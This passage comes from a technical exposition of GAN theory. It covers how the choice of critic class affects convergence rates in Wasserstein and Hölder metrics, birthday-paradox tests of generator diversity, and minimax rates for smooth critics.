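with probability at least 1 − δ. With a million data points and δ = 0.05 this is 0.013, whatever the dimension. No cleverer use of the data would improve the order of the error in n: *Minimax Estimation of Neural Net Distance* (2018) proves that simply plugging in the samples is already optimal for estimating this distance.

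Zhang and colleagues describe the choice of F as a trade-off between discrimination and generalisation. A larger F makes a small d_F more informative, but it also requires more data points for the measured d_F to be meaningful.

### Zero distance and small distance

A small critic class F can still identify P exactly if it meets Zhang and colleagues' condition that its linear span, with constants included, is dense in the bounded continuous functions. If d_F(P, Q) = 0, every f in F has the same average under P and Q, and so does every weighted sum of such functions and every uniform limit of those sums. By the density condition, these limits include all bounded continuous functions. The averages of those functions determine a distribution, so P = Q.

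The 97-neuron critic, like a single ReLU neuron, meets this condition on a bounded domain. When its output weights are very small, the logistic function is almost linear, so suitably scaled differences between critics approach individual ReLU neurons. The critic's distance is therefore zero only when Q = P, but 27.7 million points can reduce it to 0.1.

The two facts are compatible because the span allows weights of any size, while d_F uses only the functions in F. If g is a constant plus Σ wᵢfᵢ, then

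|E_P g − E_Q g| ≤ (Σ |wᵢ|) · d_F(P, Q).

If the function that best separates P from Q needs weights adding up to a million, d_F can be as small as a millionth of the gap this function measures.

We can see this on the interval [0,1] with the hinge functions max(0, x − t) as critics. Divide the interval into N equal cells, with N even. Let P and Q each be uniform on N points, with one point of each in every cell, half a cell apart. The P point is on the left in odd cells and on the right in even cells. All the mass must move half a cell, so W1 is 1/(2N). A hinge adds up the shifts in all the cells beyond t, and shifts in neighbouring cells cancel, so the hinge distance is only 1/(2N²). With N = 100, W1 is 0.005 and the hinge distance is 0.00005. The ratio is N, which we can make as large as we like.

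In one dimension, W1 still goes to zero with the hinge distance, roughly as its square root. Zhang and colleagues prove a bound for d dimensions when the critic is a single ReLU neuron. If d_F is the critic's distance, the bounded-Lipschitz distance (the Hölder IPM with s = 1) is at most of order d_F^(2/(d+3)), up to logarithms. For d = 1 the exponent is 1/2, as in the example. For d = 100, a critic's distance of one millionth gives a factor of 0.76, so the bound guarantees almost nothing.

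The weak critic is only part of the problem, however. Combined with the sampling error, this result gives a rate of n^(−1/(d+3)) in the bounded-Lipschitz distance when the generator and the training are perfect. Training on the bounded-Lipschitz distance itself gives a rate of n^(−1/d), which is only slightly faster in high dimensions. A guarantee for every possible P requires many samples with any critic, and Bai and colleagues reduce the number by restricting the generator.

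### Larger critics and pseudorandom generators

A larger critic can detect a generator that only produces a fixed list of outputs. With enough neurons, it can put a narrow peak on each listed point, and the gap then approaches 1. But in *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) give strong evidence that a larger critic is not enough in general. They assume that local pseudorandom generators exist, which is a standard assumption in cryptography. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random string into a longer one that no efficient test can tell from a truly random string, and "local" means that each output bit depends on only a few input bits.

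Under this assumption, there are ReLU generators of constant depth and polynomial size whose output stays a constant W1 distance from the target, but no critic of polynomial size, depth and steepness can detect the difference, because the gap between its average outputs on the two distributions shrinks faster than every inverse power of the dimension. This holds for a broad family of targets that a small network could generate exactly, even when the critic is far larger than the generator. The result is for exact averages, so unlimited data would not help. In the paper's experiment, a network trained to tell the output of one candidate generator from uniform noise failed to do so.

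The theorem rules out a general result that W1 must be small whenever the distance is small enough for every critic of practical size. These generators are deliberately built to be hard to detect, and the theorem does not suggest that gradient training on photographs would produce one.

### Counting distinct outputs with the birthday paradox

To find out whether trained GANs really produce few outputs, Arora and Zhang devised a test, which they describe in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (2017). In a group of 23 people, two probably share a birthday, even though there are 365 days to choose from. Likewise, a sample of about √N images from a generator with N equally likely outputs will probably contain a duplicate. The test has four steps:

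1. Draw s images from the generator.
2. Let a program pick out the 20 most similar pairs.
3. Have a person check whether any pair is a near-duplicate.
4. Repeat to find the s at which half the samples contain a duplicate.

Arora and Zhang then estimate N as s². If all outputs are equally likely, N is closer to 0.72 s², so their figures somewhat overstate the number of outputs. A better similarity program could only find more duplicates, which would lower the estimate further. If the outputs are not equally likely, the estimate depends mostly on the frequent ones. A generator that produced one image 10% of the time would probably show a duplicate within 20 draws, however varied the rest of its output. The test therefore measures an effective number of outputs and does not bound the number of rare ones.

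They applied it to GANs trained on CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities. For DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN, about 400 faces were enough, which implies at most 160,000 distinct outputs. ALI, which also trains an encoder from images back to noise, needed about 1,000 faces, implying a million. Both numbers are small for human faces. The closest training images looked clearly different from the duplicates, so the generators had not simply memorised their data.

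On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, a Stacked GAN produced repeats within 50 samples for cars and frogs, but it took 500 samples for aeroplanes, birds, deer and ships. The squares of these numbers are 2,500 and 250,000, compared with 6,000 images per class in the data set.

Arora and Zhang also trained DCGANs with discriminators of eight widths, from 16 to 128, keeping other settings fixed. Estimated diversity grew almost in proportion to the discriminator's size and then levelled off. This is the most direct evidence that the size of the critic class limits diversity in practice, though Arora and Zhang call it a crude first test. The covering bound does not predict the measured diversity. For a discriminator with a million parameters, the bound would be in the billions, thousands of times the diversity they measured.

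The answer also depends on what counts as a duplicate. *On the Biometric Capacity of Generative Face Models* (2023) estimates that StyleGAN3 can generate at most 1.43 million distinct identities if the face matcher wrongly matches 0.1% of pairs of different people, but only about 18,000 if it wrongly matches 1%.

### Diversity in GANs in 2025 and 2026

Recent GANs are much more diverse than those of 2017, but they still tend to cover less of the data than diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many steps and use no critic. The usual measure of coverage is recall, the share of real images that lie close to some generated image. For ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels, *Generative Modeling via Drifting* (2026) lists a recall of 0.28 for BigGAN-deep, 0.53 for the later StyleGAN-XL, and 0.57 and 0.59 for two diffusion-type models, DiT-XL/2 and SiT-XL/2.

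Recall can be too high because one generated image may lie close to many real ones. *CADMA* (2026) corrects for this by matching each real image to a different nearby generated image where possible, and reporting the share of real images matched. The average is 0.527 for the GANs it evaluates and 0.708 for the diffusion models. This gap is wider than the gap in recall, but it cannot be attributed to the critic alone because the models also differ in age, size and training data.

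*Scalable GANs with Transformers* (Hyun, Lee and Heo, 2025) reports a Fréchet Inception Distance of 2.18 on ImageNet, slightly better than the 2.27 of DiT-XL/2. But that metric combines realism and diversity in one number, so a model that produces realistic images can score well despite low diversity.

The best recent evidence on causes comes from Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*. They trained a small network on StackedMNIST, a data set with 1,000 equally common combinations of digits. The generator produced 693 of the combinations with the classic loss, and all 1,000 with a loss that scores each generated image relative to a real one. Both runs used the same architecture and penalised steep discriminators in the same way, so the missing combinations were due to the loss and its effect on training, and recovering them did not require a larger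 discriminator.

This weakens the case for blaming every loss of diversity on a small F. It does not contradict the theorem, since a generator with only 1,000 distinct outputs could also cover all 1,000 combinations. None of these newer studies estimates the number of distinct outputs or repeats Arora and Zhang's experiment of varying only the discriminator's size.

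## Case 2: a network critic that grows with the data, judged by a Hölder or Wasserstein metric

In Case 1 the critic's size was fixed. Here the critic grows with the sample, and we judge the generator by the Hölder IPM of smoothness s or by W1. Training still minimises d_F, but E(H,F) now goes to zero. Huang and colleagues prove that E(H,F) can shrink fast enough for the trained generator to approach P at the same rate as the sample does, so the mismatch does not worsen the rate. However, the networks in the proof are very large and very steep.

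### How a ReLU network approximates a smooth function

Let H be the Hölder functions of smoothness s on the unit cube [0,1]^d, and let F be the ReLU networks with width W and depth L. Huang and colleagues show that

E(H,F) ≤ C · (WL / (log W · log L))^(−2s/d),

where C depends on s and d but not on the network. For a given h in H, they build the approximating network in four steps.

1. Cut the cube into N^d small cubes, with N about (WL)^(2/d) if we ignore logarithms. One part of the network rounds each coordinate down to a multiple of 1/N. A ReLU network is continuous, so this staircase has narrow, steep ramps instead of jumps.
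2. Number the small cubes, and store the value of h at one corner of each. If s is above 1, store the derivatives there too.
3. Multiply the stored derivatives by powers of the distance from the corner and add them up, which gives a Taylor polynomial. ReLU networks can multiply approximately because xy is a combination of squares, and sums of sawtooth functions approximate x² very closely.
4. Repair the ramps. For each coordinate in turn, evaluate the network at x and at two points shifted slightly to either side, and take the middle of the three values. At least two of the three points lie off the ramp, so the middle value is accurate.

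Inside a small cube, h differs from its Taylor polynomial by an amount of order N^(−s), which is (WL)^(−2s/d).

The factor 2 in the exponent comes from the second step. A network of width W and depth L has about W²L weights, and ordinary interpolation stores about one value per weight. Huang and colleagues instead store W²L² binary digits by bit extraction, which packs the digits for L cubes into a single number that later layers read one digit at a time. Reading a digit takes a function that is almost a jump, and composing L of these multiplies their slopes, so the bound on the network's Lipschitz constant contains the factor 2^(L²).

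The constants are also large. For d = 2 and s = 1, the theorem needs a network with 34 layers, each up to 5.3 million neurons wide, to guarantee an error of at most 0.01. Its upper bound on the network's slope is 80 billion, although h itself has slope at most 1. Linear interpolation on a grid of 72 by 72 squares achieves the same accuracy with fewer than 100,000 neurons and slopes of at most √2. The construction is impractical, but the theorem is valuable for its exponent and for covering every combination of width and depth. Jiao and colleagues report that, for s up to 1, later work removed part of the logarithmic loss and showed the rate to be optimal in width and in depth separately.

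### The convergence theorem

Huang and colleagues assume that P lives on the unit cube and that the noise has a density. Their theorem uses networks of the following sizes:

| | Size | Other limits |
|---|---|---|
| Critic | WL of order n^(1/2) log² n | outputs between −1 and 1, Lipschitz constant at most K |
| Generator | width² × depth of order n | outputs inside the cube |

If training comes within an optimisation error ε of the minimum, the expected Hölder distance between P and Q̂ exceeds ε by at most a constant times the larger of n^(−s/d) and n^(−1/2). When d = 2s, the bound has an extra factor of log n. The result also covers W1, because on the unit cube W1 is at most √d times the Hölder distance with s = 1.

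The proof bounds the oracle inequality term by term. With WL of order n^(1/2) log² n, the ratio WL/(log W · log L) is at least of order n^(1/2), so the critic term 2 E(H,F) is of order n^(−s/d).

The generator term vanishes because the generator can copy the training data. The proof constructs a generator that sends one interval of noise values to the first data point, the next interval to the second, and so on, each with probability close to 1/n. In the gaps between the intervals, the generator moves in a straight line from one data point to the next. Shrinking these gaps brings W1(P_n, Q) arbitrarily close to zero.

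The sampling term is the minimum of d_F(P, P_n) and d_H(P, P_n), and the proof uses the second. Covering H to within δ in the sup-norm takes a number of functions whose logarithm is of order δ^(−d/s). A standard argument that combines coverings at every scale then bounds the expected value of d_H(P, P_n), up to a constant, by

min over δ of { δ + n^(−1/2) ∫ from δ to 1/2 of t^(−d/(2s)) dt }.

If d is below 2s, the integral stays bounded as δ shrinks, and the result is of order n^(−1/2). If d is above 2s, choosing δ = n^(−s/d) makes both parts of order n^(−s/d). At d = 2s, the integral grows logarithmically as δ shrinks, which produces the extra factor.

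These bounds apply to an average over samples, but the value for an individual sample is usually close to that average. With n = 10,000, the probability that d_H(P, P_n) exceeds its mean by more than 0.025 is at most 5%.

The Lipschitz limit K keeps the generator term to at most K times the smallest W1(P_n, Q). For s = 1 and a critic of fixed depth, K of order n log² n is enough to approximate every function in H. If the depth grows, K may have to grow exponentially in the square of the depth. The copying generator does not need the limit, because it puts nearly all its mass exactly on the data points. Every critic with outputs between −1 and 1 therefore has almost the same average under Q and P_n, however steep it is. The limit is needed when the generator can come close to the data points but cannot reproduce them.

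If we assume nothing about the smoothness of P, no method of estimating P from n points has a better worst-case rate, apart from the logarithmic factor at d = 2s. If training estimates averages under Q from a fixed set of noise draws, the theorem requires on the order of n^(2+2s/d) log⁶ n draws, which is more than n³ for s = 1 and d = 2.

### The rate in high dimensions

For W1 the rate when d is above 2 is n^(−1/d), the sample's own rate from Case 1:

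| d | n^(−1/d) at n = 10,000 | n^(−1/d) at n = 1,000,000 | n at which n^(−1/d) = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 100 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 10¹⁰ |
| 20 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 10²⁰ |

These numbers leave out the constant in front of the rate and, at d = 2, a factor of log n, which raises 0.01 to 0.09. A smoother metric has a faster rate but is less sensitive to fine differences between P and Q. With s = 5 and d = 20, for example, n^(−s/d) is 0.1 at n = 10,000.

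Data that fill only a small part of the space are easier to learn. A set has Minkowski dimension d* if the number of balls of radius r needed to cover it grows like r^(−d*) as r shrinks. A smooth curve has d* = 1 and a smooth surface d* = 2, whatever space they lie in. If P lives on a set of dimension d*, Huang and colleagues replace d by d* in the rate and multiply by log n. For s = 1, d = 20 and d* = 2, this lowers the figure at n = 10,000 from 0.63 to 0.09. They cite measurements that found small intrinsic dimensions in several well-known data sets.

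Noise around the set adds a term to the bound that does not shrink with more data. For s = 1, this term is 2√V, where V is the total variance of the noise. For example, noise with standard deviation 0.01 in each of 20 coordinates adds about 0.09.

A low intrinsic dimension does not reduce the critic's size. Its WL has to be of order n^(d/(2d*)) log² n, which in the example is n⁵ log² n, or more than 10²⁰ at n = 10,000. The proof still approximates h over the whole 20-dimensional cube, and the better sampling rate requires a smaller approximation error there. Most of the critic's capacity is used in regions without data, where an error matters only if the generator puts mass there. A proof that required accuracy only near the data and the generator's outputs might need a much smaller critic.

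### A critic richer than the metric

The critic class in the theorem is far richer than the metric's class H. With s = 1 and fixed depth, the critic network has about n log⁴ n weights, more than there are data points, and slopes of order n log² n, while functions in H have slope at most 1. Liang warned in 2017 that an overly complex critic class worsens the rate, even when the metric is weaker. Liang's oracle inequality includes the sampling error in d_F, which Liang's main theorem keeps small by assuming that every critic lies in a Sobolev ball with the metric's smoothness. Without that assumption, this error remains in the bound and may be large.

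The 2020 rate of Chen and colleagues reflects the same trade-off. They use a critic with about n^(d/(2s+d)) weights. The sampling error of a network class with W weights is roughly √(W/n), which is n^(−s/(2s+d)) for this critic. The approximation error is also n^(−s/(2s+d)), so a larger or smaller critic would increase one of the two errors. For s = 1 and n = 10,000, this rate is 0.1 at d = 2 and 0.66 at d = 20, compared with 0.01 and 0.63 in the table. Huang and colleagues avoid the trade-off because the minimum in their inequality lets them use the sampling error in d_H, which does not depend on the critic.

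The sampling error in d_F really is large for such a critic, and not merely hard to bound. Let P be uniform on the cube. Take a critic that equals 1 wherever the first coordinate matches that of some data point, and falls with slope K to −1 on either side. Its average over the sample is 1, and its average under P is at most −1 + 4n/K, so

d_F(P, P_n) ≥ 2 − 4n/K.

This function has only a few breakpoints per data point, so the theorem's critic class contains it once n is large. With K of order n log² n, the distance tends to 2, the largest possible value. A generator that produced P exactly would therefore get almost the worst training score, while one that copied the data would get an almost perfect score. The theorem still holds because W1(P, P_n) is small, so a generator that copies the data is also close to P in the metric.

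If the generator cannot copy the data, the price returns through the generator term, since

inf_Q d_F(P_n, Q) ≤ inf_Q d_F(P, Q) + d_F(P, P_n).

Suppose P is uniform on [0,1] and the generator can produce only uniform distributions on [θ, θ + 1], with θ between 0 and 1. Let n = 100, and let the critics be all functions with values between −1 and 1 and slope at most K = 40,000. By the same argument as before, every θ gives a training distance between 1.99 and 2. An optimisation error of 0.01 therefore allows θ = 1, where W1 is 1, even though θ = 0 matches P exactly. With 1-Lipschitz critics and exact training, the expected W1 error would be at most 0.1.

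The generator term is also harder to keep small when we train on a smoothed version of the sample. Smoothing can improve the rate if P has a smooth density. For a density of smoothness 1 in 20 dimensions, Huang and colleagues obtain n^(−1/11) in W1, which is 0.43 at n = 10,000, compared with 0.63 without smoothing. But the generator must then approximate a density instead of n points. Its W1 error falls only as the number of weights to the power −1/20, and the bound multiplies this error by K, which is of order n^(20/11). To make the product small enough, the theorem uses a generator with about n³⁸ weights. Limiting the critic's slope would reduce this number, so such a limit matters most when the generator does not simply copy the data.

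### Limiting the weights instead of the size

We can also let the critic be as wide as we like and limit the size of its weights. In their review, Jiao and colleagues consider ReLU networks with a weight-norm budget κ, a limit on the combined norm of the layers that also limits the critic's slope. If the network is wide and deep enough, then

E(H,F) ≤ C · κ^(−s/(d+1)).

A budget of order n^((d+1)/d) reduces this to n^(−s/d) and gives the same convergence rate as before. At n = 10,000, the budget is a million for d = 2 and about 16,000 for d = 20. The second budget is smaller only because the target error is much larger. To reduce κ^(−1/(d+1)) to 0.1, the budget must be 1,000 for d = 2 and 10²¹ for d = 20.

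Once the network is large enough, extra neurons do not affect this bound, so the result applies to critics with many more weights than data points. It still relies on the minimum in the oracle inequality, because norm-based bounds on the critic's own sampling error usually grow in proportion to κ/√n, which is useless for a budget above n. The result also assumes exact averages under Q, so with a finite number of noise draws we have to bound the error S_m separately.

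### ReLU and GroupSort critics with slope at most 1

The critics so far can be much steeper than the functions that define W1. If every critic is 1-Lipschitz, the mismatch adds at most 2 E(H,F) to the error, by the general bound. A simple way to ensure this is to bound the weights of each layer. Biau, Sangnier and Tanielian (2021), in *Some Theoretical Insights into Wasserstein GANs*, require each row of the first weight matrix to have Euclidean length at most 1, and the absolute values in each row of the later matrices to sum to at most 1. In practice, designers often penalise steepness instead of bounding it.

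With ReLU activations, these limits exclude many useful functions. For example, |x| equals max(0, x) + max(0, −x), whose two output weights sum to 2, so the limit allows only half of this function. Adding layers does not help. For a function to have slope 1 on one side of zero and −1 on the other, every neuron that contributes to the output would have to be active on both sides and have the same property itself. Tracing this back through the layers, a linear function would have to change slope, which is impossible. Biau and colleagues cite a general result of this kind, by Anil and co-authors, as their reason for not using ReLU critics.

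They use GroupSort instead, an activation that sorts neurons in pairs, with the larger value first. Applied to x and −x, its first output is |x|, so one pair of neurons with weights of size 1 is enough to represent the absolute value. It can also reproduce ReLU, because sorting x and 0 gives max(0, x) as the first output.

The difference can change which generator training prefers. Let P be a fair coin with faces −1 and +1, and compare two possible generators:

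| Q | W1 | ReLU critic with bounded weights | GroupSort critic with the same bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| the point 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| a fair coin with faces −0.3 and 1.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The second generator is better in W1, but the ReLU critic assigns the first a smaller distance. Multiplying the ReLU critic by 2 would correct the first row but make the second wrong. A larger weight budget lets ReLU networks approximate |x| and every other function in H, but it also allows functions with a Lipschitz constant above 1, so d_F can exceed W1.

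GroupSort critics can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded domain without exceeding slope 1. Biau and colleagues use this fact, also due to Anil and co-authors, to bound the loss from training on d_F instead of W1. They define the loss as the W1 error of the generator that minimises d_F(P, Q), minus the smallest W1 error available. It is at most the largest value of

W1(P, Q) − d_F(P, Q)

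over all Q that the generator can produce. For any threshold above zero, they prove that some GroupSort critic brings this quantity below it, provided the generator's weights are bounded. The domain itself may be unbounded, because the condition involves only P and the available Q. Unlike the theorem of Huang and colleagues, this one does not say how wide or deep the critic must be.

In special cases a tiny critic is enough. If P and Q are supported on two separate intervals of the same line, W1 is the distance between their means. A linear function of slope 1 attains this distance, and a GroupSort network with two hidden neurons can represent that function.

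The critic's distance d_F can also be well below W1 and still rank generators usefully. Suppose W1(P, Q) always lies between a and b times the same increasing function of d_F(P, Q). Biau and colleagues show that almost minimising d_F then gives a W1 error that exceeds the smallest achievable by at most about (b − a) times that function's value at the smallest d_F. If the generator can produce P, this excess is zero.

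They tested how closely d_F and W1 move together on mixtures of two-dimensional normal distributions with 1, 4, 9 or 25 components. For each number of components they drew 40 random pairs of mixtures, estimated W1 from samples of 4,096 points, and trained GroupSort critics with hidden layers of 20 neurons. The relation was tighter with four hidden layers than with one. For a critic of fixed depth, it became looser when they pooled simple and complex mixtures, so a critic that ranks a narrow family of generators well may do worse on a broader one.

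## Case 3: a critic smoother than the metric

Unlike in Case 2, the critic network cannot approximate every function in the evaluation class, however large it grows. The metric is still W1, but every critic has bounded derivatives up to some order s above 1, so F contains no functions with sharp corners and the sup-norm term E(H,F) stays above a fixed positive number. If P and Q have smooth densities, a small critic distance can still force W1 to be small. A smooth critic has little sensitivity only to rapid oscillations, and smooth densities cannot oscillate both rapidly and strongly.

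On a circle of circumference 2π, with distance measured along the circle, let H be the 1-Lipschitz functions and let F be the functions whose first two derivatives lie between −1 and 1. The zigzag that climbs at slope 1 halfway round and then falls back at slope −1 has a range of π. A function in F must level off gradually at its highest and lowest points, which limits its range to π − 1, so it differs from the zigzag by at least 1/2 at some point. No function in H is harder to approximate, because averaging any h in H over all points within distance 1 gives a function in F that stays within 1/2 of h. So E(H,F) is exactly 1/2, and the general bound is W1 ≤ d_F + 1. More data or a larger network would not reduce the 1 in this bound.

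### One wave on a circle

Let Q be uniform on the circle, and let P have density 1 + a cos(kθ) relative to Q. The frequency k is a whole number and the amplitude a is between 0 and 1. Write avg for the average round the circle. For any h in H, integration by parts gives

E_P h − E_Q h = a · avg[h cos(kθ)] = −(a/k) · avg[h′ sin(kθ)] ≤ (a/k) · avg|sin(kθ)| = 2a/(πk).

A zigzag with k peaks attains this value, so W1 = 0.64 a/k. For critics whose first s derivatives lie between −1 and 1, integrating by parts s times gives d_F = 0.64 a/k^s for every k ≥ 2.

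W1 is therefore k^(s−1) times the critic's distance, and a high enough frequency makes this ratio as large as we like. Smoothness limits the damage. Suppose the b-th derivative of P's density is at most 1. Each derivative multiplies the amplitude of the wave by k, so a k^b ≤ 1. Now write r = (b+1)/(b+s). Counting the powers of a and k confirms that

W1 = d_F^r · (0.64 a k^b)^(1−r).

The second factor is at most 1, which leaves

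W1 ≤ d_F^((b+1)/(b+s)).

Suppose that s = 2 and training has brought the critic's distance down to 0.001. If b = 1, W1 is at most 0.001^(2/3) = 0.01. The worst wave has frequency 8 and amplitude 0.10, and its W1 is 0.008. If b = 0, so that only the size of the density is limited, W1 is at most 0.001^(1/2), or about 0.03. The worst wave then has frequency 25 and nearly full amplitude, with a W1 of 0.025. The guarantee weakens as the critic becomes smoother and improves as the density does:

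| Bound on W1 when d_F = 0.001 | b = 0 | b = 1 | b = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 2 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.004 |
| s = 3 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| s = 5 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

### Many waves at once

The difference between two densities is usually a sum of many waves. For s = 2 and b = 1, a short argument covers them all at once. For any h in H, let f(θ) be the average of h over the points within distance w of θ, where w is at most 1.

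1. The function f has slope at most 1 and second derivative at most 1/w. So wf belongs to F, and the gap that f detects is at most d_F/w.
2. Averaging multiplies a wave of frequency k by sin(kw)/(kw), which differs from 1 by at most (kw)²/6. The remainder h − f therefore keeps at most that fraction of each wave in h.
3. The slope of h is at most 1. Suppose the slope of the difference between the two densities is also at most 1 in root mean square. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, with one factor of k assigned to each slope, then limits the gap that h − f detects to w²/6.

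Adding the two parts gives W1 ≤ d_F/w + w²/6. The best window is w = (3 d_F)^(1/3), for which

W1 ≤ 1.04 d_F^(2/3).

At d_F = 0.001 this is 0.0104, almost the same as for a single wave. The critic only has to match h on the slow waves, where two smooth densities can differ substantially, so it doesn't have to be close to h at every point.

### Distributions on different manifolds

On the circle P and Q share a domain and have densities on it. A generator with low-dimensional noise puts its output on a thin surface that may not even touch the surface holding the data. Stéphanovitch, Aamari and Levrard (2023), in *Wasserstein Generative Adversarial Networks Are Minimax Optimal Distribution Estimators*, extend the inequality to this situation. Write d_γ for the Hölder IPM of smoothness γ, so that d_1 is equivalent to W1 on a bounded domain. Their Theorem 5.1 says that

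d_γ(P, Q) ≤ C log(1/ε)⁴ · { d_{b+1}(P, Q)^((b+γ)/(2b+1)) + ε }

for every ε between 0 and 1 and every γ from 1 to b + 1. For γ = 1 the exponent is the one from the circle with s = b + 1. The theorem makes four assumptions:

- P and Q are the distributions of g*(U) and g(U), where U is uniform on a d-dimensional torus (a cube with opposite faces joined). Both maps have bounded derivatives up to order b + 1, with b at least 1.
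- Both maps are one-to-one, and their images are manifolds that neither bend too sharply nor come too close to themselves.
- The map g* does not compress any direction by more than a fixed factor. This gives P a density of smoothness b on its manifold.
- The distance d_{b+1}(P, Q) is already below some constant.

The proof moves the mass of Q in two stages. First, a smooth projection moves Q onto the manifold of P, and how far the mass moves depends on how far apart the two manifolds are. Both distributions then have densities on the same manifold, so the frequency argument used on the circle applies there too. The usual projection to the nearest point has one derivative too few, so Stéphanovitch and colleagues construct a smoother substitute.

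A wavy circle shows why the first stage leads to the same exponent. Let P be uniform on the unit circle in the plane, and let Q be the result of moving each point to radius 1 + a cos(kθ). W1 is 0.64a, because every point moves radially. If a critic has s bounded derivatives, its radial slope has only s − 1, so d_F is about a/k^(s−1). A map with b + 1 bounded derivatives keeps a below about k^(−(b+1)). Eliminating k again gives W1 of order d_F^((b+1)/(b+s)).

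Because of the logarithmic factor, the theorem is useful for convergence rates but not for specific numerical bounds. With b = 1 and d_{b+1} = 0.001, the power is 0.01. Setting ε to the same value gives log(1/ε)⁴ ≈ 450, so the bound is about 9C, which is too large to be informative. The averaging argument on the circle needed no logarithm, so the factor may come partly from the method of proof.

### Minimax rates under smooth metrics

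The minimax rate in a metric is the error of the best possible estimator on the hardest P in a given class. Suppose P has a density of Sobolev smoothness b on the d-dimensional unit cube, and the metric is the Sobolev IPM of smoothness s. The rate is then the larger of

n^(−(b+s)/(2b+d)) and n^(−1/2).

Liang proved in 2017 that no estimator can converge faster than the first of these rates, but the upper bound in that paper was slower. *Nonparametric Density Estimation with Adversarial Losses* (Singh, Uppal and colleagues, 2018) and a later paper by Liang proved upper bounds that match the lower bound.

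We can obtain the rate by counting waves. There are about m^d waves with frequency up to m, and we can estimate the amplitude of each from the sample with an error of about n^(−1/2). The metric divides an error at frequency k by k^s. If s is below d/2 and we keep only the waves up to frequency m, the sampling error adds up to about n^(−1/2) m^(d/2−s). Dropping the other waves adds an error of at most about m^(−(b+s)). These two errors are equal at m = n^(1/(2b+d)), which gives the rate.

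This cutoff does not depend on s. Singh and colleagues point out that the best amount of smoothing is the same as for ordinary root-mean-square error. So one estimate can be optimal in many metrics, and its error looks smaller in the smoother ones. For b = 1, d = 10 and n = 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms:

| Smoothness of the metric | Best possible error | Bound for the raw sample, n^(−s/d) |
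|---|---|---|
| s = 1 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| s = 2 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| s = 3 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| s = 5 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

An error of 0.01 at s = 5 is no better than an error of 0.22 at s = 1, because the exponent in the circle's formula is 1/3 when b = 1 and s = 5, and 0.01^(1/3) is 0.22. Once s exceeds d/2, the rate is n^(−1/2) for any class of distributions, however rough. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign of how weak the metric has become.

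Uppal, Singh and Póczos (2019), in *Nonparametric Density Estimation and Convergence of GANs under Besov IPM Losses*, allow functions that are much rougher in some places than in others. A Besov class has a smoothness and also a power that controls how roughness is averaged over space. Let u be this power for the density and v for the metric. An infinite power requires the same smoothness everywhere. If v is infinite, as it is for W1 and TV, the rate is the same as in the Sobolev case. If 1/u + 1/v is at least 1 and b is at least d/u, the rate is the largest of the two terms above and

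n^(−(b + s + d(1 − 1/u − 1/v)) / (2b + d(1 − 2/u))),

up to logarithms. The new term comes from a few large errors where the density varies sharply. A larger s still makes every term except n^(−1/2) smaller.

The method of smoothing also matters under such metrics. For d = 4, u = 2, v = 1.2, b = 2 and s = 0.5, the best rate is n^(−0.29), but the raw sample and kernel estimates with a single bandwidth can do no better than n^(−0.22). At n = 10,000 these rates are 0.07 and 0.13. Uppal and colleagues attain the faster rate by expanding the density in wavelets, which are waves confined to small regions, and discarding the fine-scale coefficients that are too small to distinguish from noise. They show that a large enough GAN trained on this estimate instead of the raw sample attains the same rate, provided that the optimisation is exact and both the density and the metric are smooth enough.

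### One GAN for a whole range of metrics

Stéphanovitch and colleagues train on the raw sample and let a smooth critic do the regularising. Suppose first that b + 1 is below d/2. They give the critic smoothness b + 1 and prove that the trained generator satisfies, up to logarithms,

d_{b+1}(P, Q̂) ≤ n^(−(2b+1)/(2b+d)) on average.

The interpolation inequality raises this to the power (b+γ)/(2b+1). The factor 2b + 1 cancels, leaving n^(−(b+γ)/(2b+d)), the minimax rate for d_γ. A single trained generator therefore attains the optimal rate, up to logarithms, for every γ from 1 to b + 1. With b = 1, d = 10 and n = 10,000, the error is about 0.10 in the critic's own distance and 0.22 in W1.

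This W1 guarantee is better than the one for a critic that matches W1. If F contains every function of Hölder smoothness 1, the bound is n^(−1/d), or 0.40 in the same example. Such a critic detects random irregularities in the sample, so a low training score partly reflects how well the generator reproduces them. A smoother critic is largely insensitive to these irregularities. Stéphanovitch and colleagues therefore suggest matching the critic's smoothness to the target's when the target is smoother than the metric's functions.

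They also say that the gap between the metric and the critic's distance need not be small. The critic's scores only have to lead to a good generator, and they may be on a different scale from the metric. In the example, the two distances differ by more than 0.1 even at the optimal rate.

The network critic only approximates the smooth class, which introduces a second approximation error. Its sup-norm error is of order n^(−(b+1)/(2b+d)), or 0.22 in the example, which is more than the target of 0.10. However, the resulting loss is at most the error in the critic's gradient times a power of the distance between P and Q̂, up to logarithms and a small remainder. The loss therefore shrinks as the generator improves, and at the optimal rate it is no larger than the other terms.

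Making the critic smoother eventually stops helping. For densities of smoothness 3 in four dimensions, the minimax rate in W1 is n^(−0.4), or 0.025 at n = 10,000. A critic of smoothness 3 can reach only n^(−1/2) in its own distance, and the circle's exponent of 2/3 converts this to n^(−1/3) in W1, or 0.046. A critic of smoothness 2 also reaches n^(−1/2), but its exponent is 4/5, which gives the minimax rate of n^(−0.4). Stéphanovitch and colleagues therefore cap the critic's smoothness at d/2.

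The result still describes an idealised GAN. The networks are sums of approximate wavelets, with tanh or squared-ReLU activations because ordinary ReLU networks have corners. The critic needs a coefficient for every wavelet in the surrounding space. For data of intrinsic dimension 4 in 20 dimensions, with b = 1 and n = 10,000, that is more than 10¹³ coefficients, although Stéphanovitch and colleagues call the classes tractable. The torus assumption also prevents P from consisting of separate clusters, because a continuous image of a torus is connected.

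### Atoms and rough densities

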